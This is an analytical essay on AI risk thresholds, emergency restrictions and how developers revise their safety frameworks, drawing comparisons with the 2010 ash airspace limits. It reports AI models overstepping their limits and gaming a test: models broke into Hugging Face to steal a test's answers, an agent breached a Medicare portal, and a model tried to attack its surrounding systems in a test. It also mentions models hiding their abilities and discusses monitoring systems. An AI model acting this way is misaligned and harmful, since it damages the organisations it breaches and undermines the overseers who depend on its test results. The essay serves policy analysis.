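Some proposals include a range of responses. A voluntary Chinese framework described by Zhang and colleagues has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines" that can lead to limits on development or release. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could be limited to certain users, purposes or means of access. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) includes the option of returning to an earlier version of a system, and recognises that shutting a system down could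 disrupt critical infrastructure. However, its emergency power depends on a "covered incident", so it is less useful before anything has gone wrong.

The FRONTIER Act would also limit how the government could repeat its June action. An order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), federal officials could not use any other means to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials who gave a different reason, such as fear of foreign spies, might still be able to use export controls.

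### Where the ash comparison breaks down

A regulator who closes airspace a day late can still protect the next day's flights, and the ash falls out of the air within days or weeks. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall them, because anyone may have a copy. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone acting with it, so it probably wouldn't reach a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. This gives a regulator a strong reason to restrict a model before release if the company plans to publish its weights, but a much weaker one if the model runs only on the company's own computers. Anthropic switched off two models of that second kind within hours, although attackers keep whatever they obtained before the switch-off.

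Unlike volcanic ash, attackers adapt to safeguards. They share ways around a filter and move to targets that are still vulnerable, so the share of losses that a safeguard prevents tends to fall over time. A regulator should therefore leave a larger safety margin than a single test suggests, and test again after release. But if a few months of limited access let defenders repair the flaws a model can find, the model becomes less dangerous and the case for keeping the restriction weakens.

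An AI developer creates the hazard and also produces much of the evidence about it. In 2010 the airlines had a stake in the results of their test flights, but they had no influence over how much ash there was, and scientists could measure it independently. This difference is a reason for outside testing and for placing a heavier burden of proof on the developer. Both matter more when a company reports that its model is harmless than when it reports a danger, as OpenAI did with Astra.

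Some people think the loss from an AI catastrophe could have no upper limit, unlike the loss from one air crash. A larger L lowers the probability at which restricting access breaks even. If the loss in the earlier example were $2 trillion instead of $16 billion, limiting access would break even at a 0.1% chance of danger. A model would have to pass the better test four times to bring the chance of danger from 10% to below 0.1%, and the tests would have to be independent. They wouldn't be if the model had learned to hide its abilities.

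If the possible loss has no limit, the rule stops being useful, because any probability above zero would justify any restriction, however severe. The same argument would also count against any restriction that could conceivably lead to catastrophe, for example by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. A regulator can avoid this by asking how large a probability of catastrophe society will accept, as nuclear regulators do, without weighing the size of the loss. The answer is a value judgement that better testing can't provide.

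Closing British airspace protected flights over Britain whatever other countries did, but restricting one company's model protects people only until a rival offers the same ability. Suppose a rival does so after three months, and the damage from a dangerous model would be spread evenly over the year. A year of limited access would then prevent an eighth of the loss instead of half, and the break-even probability would rise from 12.5% to 50%. If the regulator lifted the restriction when the rival's model came out, the cost would also fall to a quarter, and the break-even probability would return to 12.5%. So competition is mainly an argument for shorter restrictions, or for ones that cover every developer. An American law could cover every American company, but it would have little power over a foreign one that publishes its weights.

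## How should an AI threshold be revised after it has been used?

A company or regulator should revise an AI threshold when new evidence changes its estimate of the danger, and should say in advance what evidence would count. A few months without an attack are weak evidence, especially if access to the model was restricted. Real incidents are better evidence, but in the best-documented one of 2026, a model attacked outsiders during its developer's own tests, a danger that the thresholds hardly covered. Developers have often revised their thresholds, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a revision corrected a mistake or removed an obstacle.

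### Changing the number, the measure or the burden of proof

People can revise a threshold by changing the number, what they measure, or who has to show that the activity is safe. The ash limit changed in all three ways. It rose from 2 to 4 milligrams per cubic metre, its measure changed from concentration to dose, and airlines' safety cases replaced airspace closures.

Few AI thresholds contain a number, so the closest equivalent to raising or lowering one is to require more or less of the same ability before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company decided the levels of ability it had first considered did not justify those safeguards. From then on, a model that reached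 those levels only had to undergo more tests.

A revision can change what a threshold measures so that it tracks the harm more closely, for example by replacing a test score with how much the model helps people beyond the tools they already have. Anthropic did something like this in May 2026, when it rewrote its upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it would significantly help expert-backed teams cause far more damage than COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, to make a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold requires less harm but more help from the model, so it is hard to say whether it is stricter overall.

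The new wording also compares the team with one that has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline is fixed, unlike the one in Anthropic's severity scale for bypasses. Testers could make part of this comparison by giving a control group only old models, but they can't let either group build the weapon.

OpenAI proposed a different measure at the end of 2026. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants AI developers to agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first check would be how well people can monitor a model. This would have counted against Astra, which behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most tests but which OpenAI found harder to monitor. The proposal doesn't say where the limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

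*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) shifts the burden of proof to the developer by assuming that a system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it isn't. A company's framework sets thresholds for all its models, but in a safety case the developer also has to explain why a particular model that stays below them is safe enough for a particular use.

In one example, the developer's case must show that the model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer allows for improvements from a year of better prompting and tools, and from some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case. The developer therefore knows from the start what will force a revision.

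By the rule of three, demonstrating a risk that low from a safety record would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer would instead have to argue that the model lacks the necessary abilities, and that argument relies on the same tests as a capability threshold. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics in other industries say safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work. They recommend independent review, which would help only if the reviewers knew enough to find the weak points.

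### What quiet months prove

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a newly released model is dangerous. A dangerous model would cause a detectable incident with a probability of 5% a month, and a harmless one would never cause any (all invented figures). A dangerous model then has a 54% chance of getting through a year without a detected incident (0.95^12). After a quiet year, the probability that the model is dangerous is:

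(0.30 × 0.54) ÷ (0.30 × 0.54 + 0.70) = 19%

So a year without an incident lowers the regulator's suspicion only from 30% to 19%, and lowering it to 5% would take about 41 months without one. Developers replace their models much faster than that. For example, OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after the broad release of GPT-5.6.

Quiet months are even weaker evidence if people miss some incidents or if the company restricts access. The table starts from the same 30% suspicion, and its last row covers the case where restrictions prevent four out of five incidents.

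| If the model is dangerous | Chance of a detected incident per month | Suspicion after 6 quiet months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access, every incident detected | 5% | 24% | 19% | 6% |
| Open access, half of incidents detected | 2.5% | 27% | 24% | 15% |
| Restricted access, every incident detected | 1% | 29% | 28% | 23% |

A year without incidents under restrictions is a reason to keep them, because they may be working. The regulator has still learned little about whether the model is safe without them, so the year does little to justify lifting them. The CAA had the same problem in May 2010, when it removed the buffer around dense ash partly because flights outside the buffer had been safe.

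Recent months should count less than earlier ones because incidents can take a long time to be reported. Attackers also need time to learn what a new model can do, so the risk may rise during the first months after release.

### Checking the tests against real incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. According to The Decoder, they carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days to steal the test's answers, and also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that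 OpenAI had not released.

Earlier tests had not predicted a break-in like this. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical because it could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found low success rates against real software and noted that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws. The break-in doesn't clearly contradict these results, because Hugging Face's systems may not have counted as hardened and the stronger model also took part. The system card's more useful warning was that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what its user intended.

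OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, a lower capability threshold for release would not have helped much, because the danger arose inside the company. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring whenever models at Sol's level or above use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. In its August statement, OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

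OpenAI also built a new test from the incident. It gives a model very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a test modelled on one incident is better at catching a repeat than at predicting a different kind of failure.

The breach of an Australian Medicare portal is harder to compare with earlier tests. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached the health data portal in June and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Tests like those for OpenAI's hacking thresholds measure whether a model can break in when someone tells it to, not how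 often an agent will overstep its instructions. To check the tests' predictions against this breach, a regulator would need to know which model the agent used, what access it had and how well protected the portal was. The three-month delay also matters, because until September the Australian government would have counted June as a month without an incident.

Deliberate attacks test a different prediction. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The company had no formal hacking threshold to check against the campaign.

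OpenAI's test results from the same period show how fast the evidence was changing. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach its High level, and it first treated a model as High in February 2026. By then, attackers had automated most of an espionage campaign with a rival's model. This suggests that skilled attackers can do a lot with models below the level at which companies expect serious trouble. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in late 2026 also support this, because the attackers used cheap open models that a threshold for the newest models would not have affected.

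### How developers have revised their own thresholds

The table shows some of the main revisions. Most of them loosened some requirements and tightened others.

| Revision | What became looser | What became stricter | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three, and no fixed safety margin | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and reports on capabilities and safeguards | Frequent tests left too little time to improve them, and nobody could predict the right margin |
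| OpenAI, April 2025 | No compulsory tests for persuasion, and a clause about matching rivals | Reports on how well safeguards work | A sharper focus on the most serious risks |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security need not stop certain insiders | Nothing | Few employees could steal a model, and a widely shared bypass was the likelier danger |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause, and no promise of the strongest security | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals | Pausing alone could let less careful rivals take the lead |
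| Anthropic, July 2026 | Fewer employees need to see the full Risk Reports | The company must disclose when it has removed material from them | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025, mostly by adding to it. In February it recommended a level of security for each threshold. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety case reviews to some uses inside the company.

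Anthropic's log (Anthropic, 2026) also lists four ways in which the company fell short of its first policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test without changing the policy, left out some basic elicitation techniques, and had one set of tests that was not designed to establish the required safety margin. The remedy for three of the four included changing the policy. That can be reasonable, since a company can't keep to a margin that nobody knows how to measure, but a record of compliance means little if companies relax every requirement they miss.

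The February 2026 revision was the most contested. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would stop developing or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable, although a footnote let it relax its standards if competitors had lower ones. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version removed this implied promise and moved the strongest security requirements into a list of industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

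Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, also report the argument that if crossing a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed it. The forecasters who estimated ash concentrations had no such incentive, since they did not bear the cost of closing airspace.

Anthropic's rewrite shows why the incentive matters. On 10 February, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. On 24 February, it removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. The old threshold may have been badly designed, and Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's risks anyway. Still, the timing gave outsiders good reason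 to wonder whether the company was correcting the threshold or avoiding it.

Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They came to see the rewrite more favourably because they thought an honest statement of what Anthropic would do was better than a promise it was unlikely to keep. Anthropic had not weakened its existing protections. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this didn't address its critics' broader complaint, because being free to pause is not a commitment to do so.

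The same version removed references to hacking, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. Less than two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

AI Lab Watch criticised the High threshold for hacking in OpenAI's April 2025 framework as vague and thought the Critical one sounded extremely high. Astra reached the Critical threshold less than a year and a half later, sooner than many people expected and before OpenAI had finished rewriting the framework. Axios reported in August 2026 that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI said its tighter measures were not just a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, covers safeguards during research and internal use as well as after release.

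*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure written commitments, not what the companies do, and the study came out before Anthropic's rewrite. The study found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that without a change log outsiders can't easily distinguish a legitimate adjustment from a weaker standard. Anthropic publishes such a log, but the February case shows that a log isn't always enough, because a company can give a reasonable explanation for a change that also suits it.

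### Rules for the next revision

Naming the evidence in advance would make convenient revisions easier to spot. Anthropic specified tests in 2023 but stopped because its most accurate tests changed too often. A promise that names only the kind of evidence should last longer. For example, a company could promise to review its ratings whenever a model below its highest threshold breaks into a real organisation. The Hugging Face break-in would have triggered that review.

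The same approach can prevent a company from loosening a threshold too early. Suppose a company promises to relax its biological safeguards only if a laboratory trial measures how many times as likely AI makes success, and the upper end of the 95% interval is below 1.5 (an invented standard). The trial of novices with mid-2025 models would not meet this standard because its interval went up to 2.62, so the company would have to keep its safeguards.

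Emergency limits should have an expiry date, or they can outlast the emergency. But a limit that lapses automatically would often do so on very little evidence. In the example above, three quiet months lower the regulator's suspicion only from 30% to 27%, even with open access. It makes more sense to choose a date when a particular test will be finished, and to require a new decision then, with reasons. OpenAI instead restarted its largest training run once it had met new security requirements. A condition like that ties the decision to safety, but it also needs a review date in case nobody can meet it. The case for an expiry date is weaker when a precaution is a small burden, as Anthropic's filters for biological weapons probably are for most users.

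Publishing the evidence would let outsiders check whether a revision follows from it. After the Hugging Face break-in, other AI executives pressed OpenAI for details, and the company promised to publish a technical report after finishing its review, according to Fortune (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, and OpenAI agreed to work with it on an outside assessment. A useful report can state which model was involved, which safeguards were on, what the tests had predicted and how long detection took, and it doesn't have to explain how the attack worked.

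The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger, but the bill might not require developers to report a similar incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires reports only of certain events that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a structured test.

The people who gain from a release should not be the only ones who decide whether a threshold has been crossed or should move. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a model crosses its AI research threshold and the public report leaves out important information.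 Since April the trust has also been able to demand an outside review. This is a real improvement, because otherwise the need for a review would depend on the company's own judgement about the threshold.

Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies' policies earned no credit for internal audits. Even the existence of an internal safety team can be disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI denied it. Excluding developers completely isn't practical, because they know their models best, just as the engine makers knew their engines. But they can supply the evidence while someone else makes the decision.

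Finally, companies should record false alarms and missed dangers together, since either count is misleading alone. OpenAI could start with its new monitoring system. When the system raises one of its most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Suppose the system raises 100 alerts, of which 5 are real, and people discover another 5 incidents that it missed (invented figures). The system has caught half of the real incidents, with 19 false alarms for each. Someone who saw only the alerts would know about the false alarms but not the missed incidents.

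It may not become clearer whether restricting a whole model was a false alarm until a developer releases an open model with similar abilities. If criminals then do little with the open model, the restriction may have been unnecessary. But defenders will have had months to fix their systems by then, possibly with help from the restricted model, so the comparison will tend to understate how useful the restriction was.
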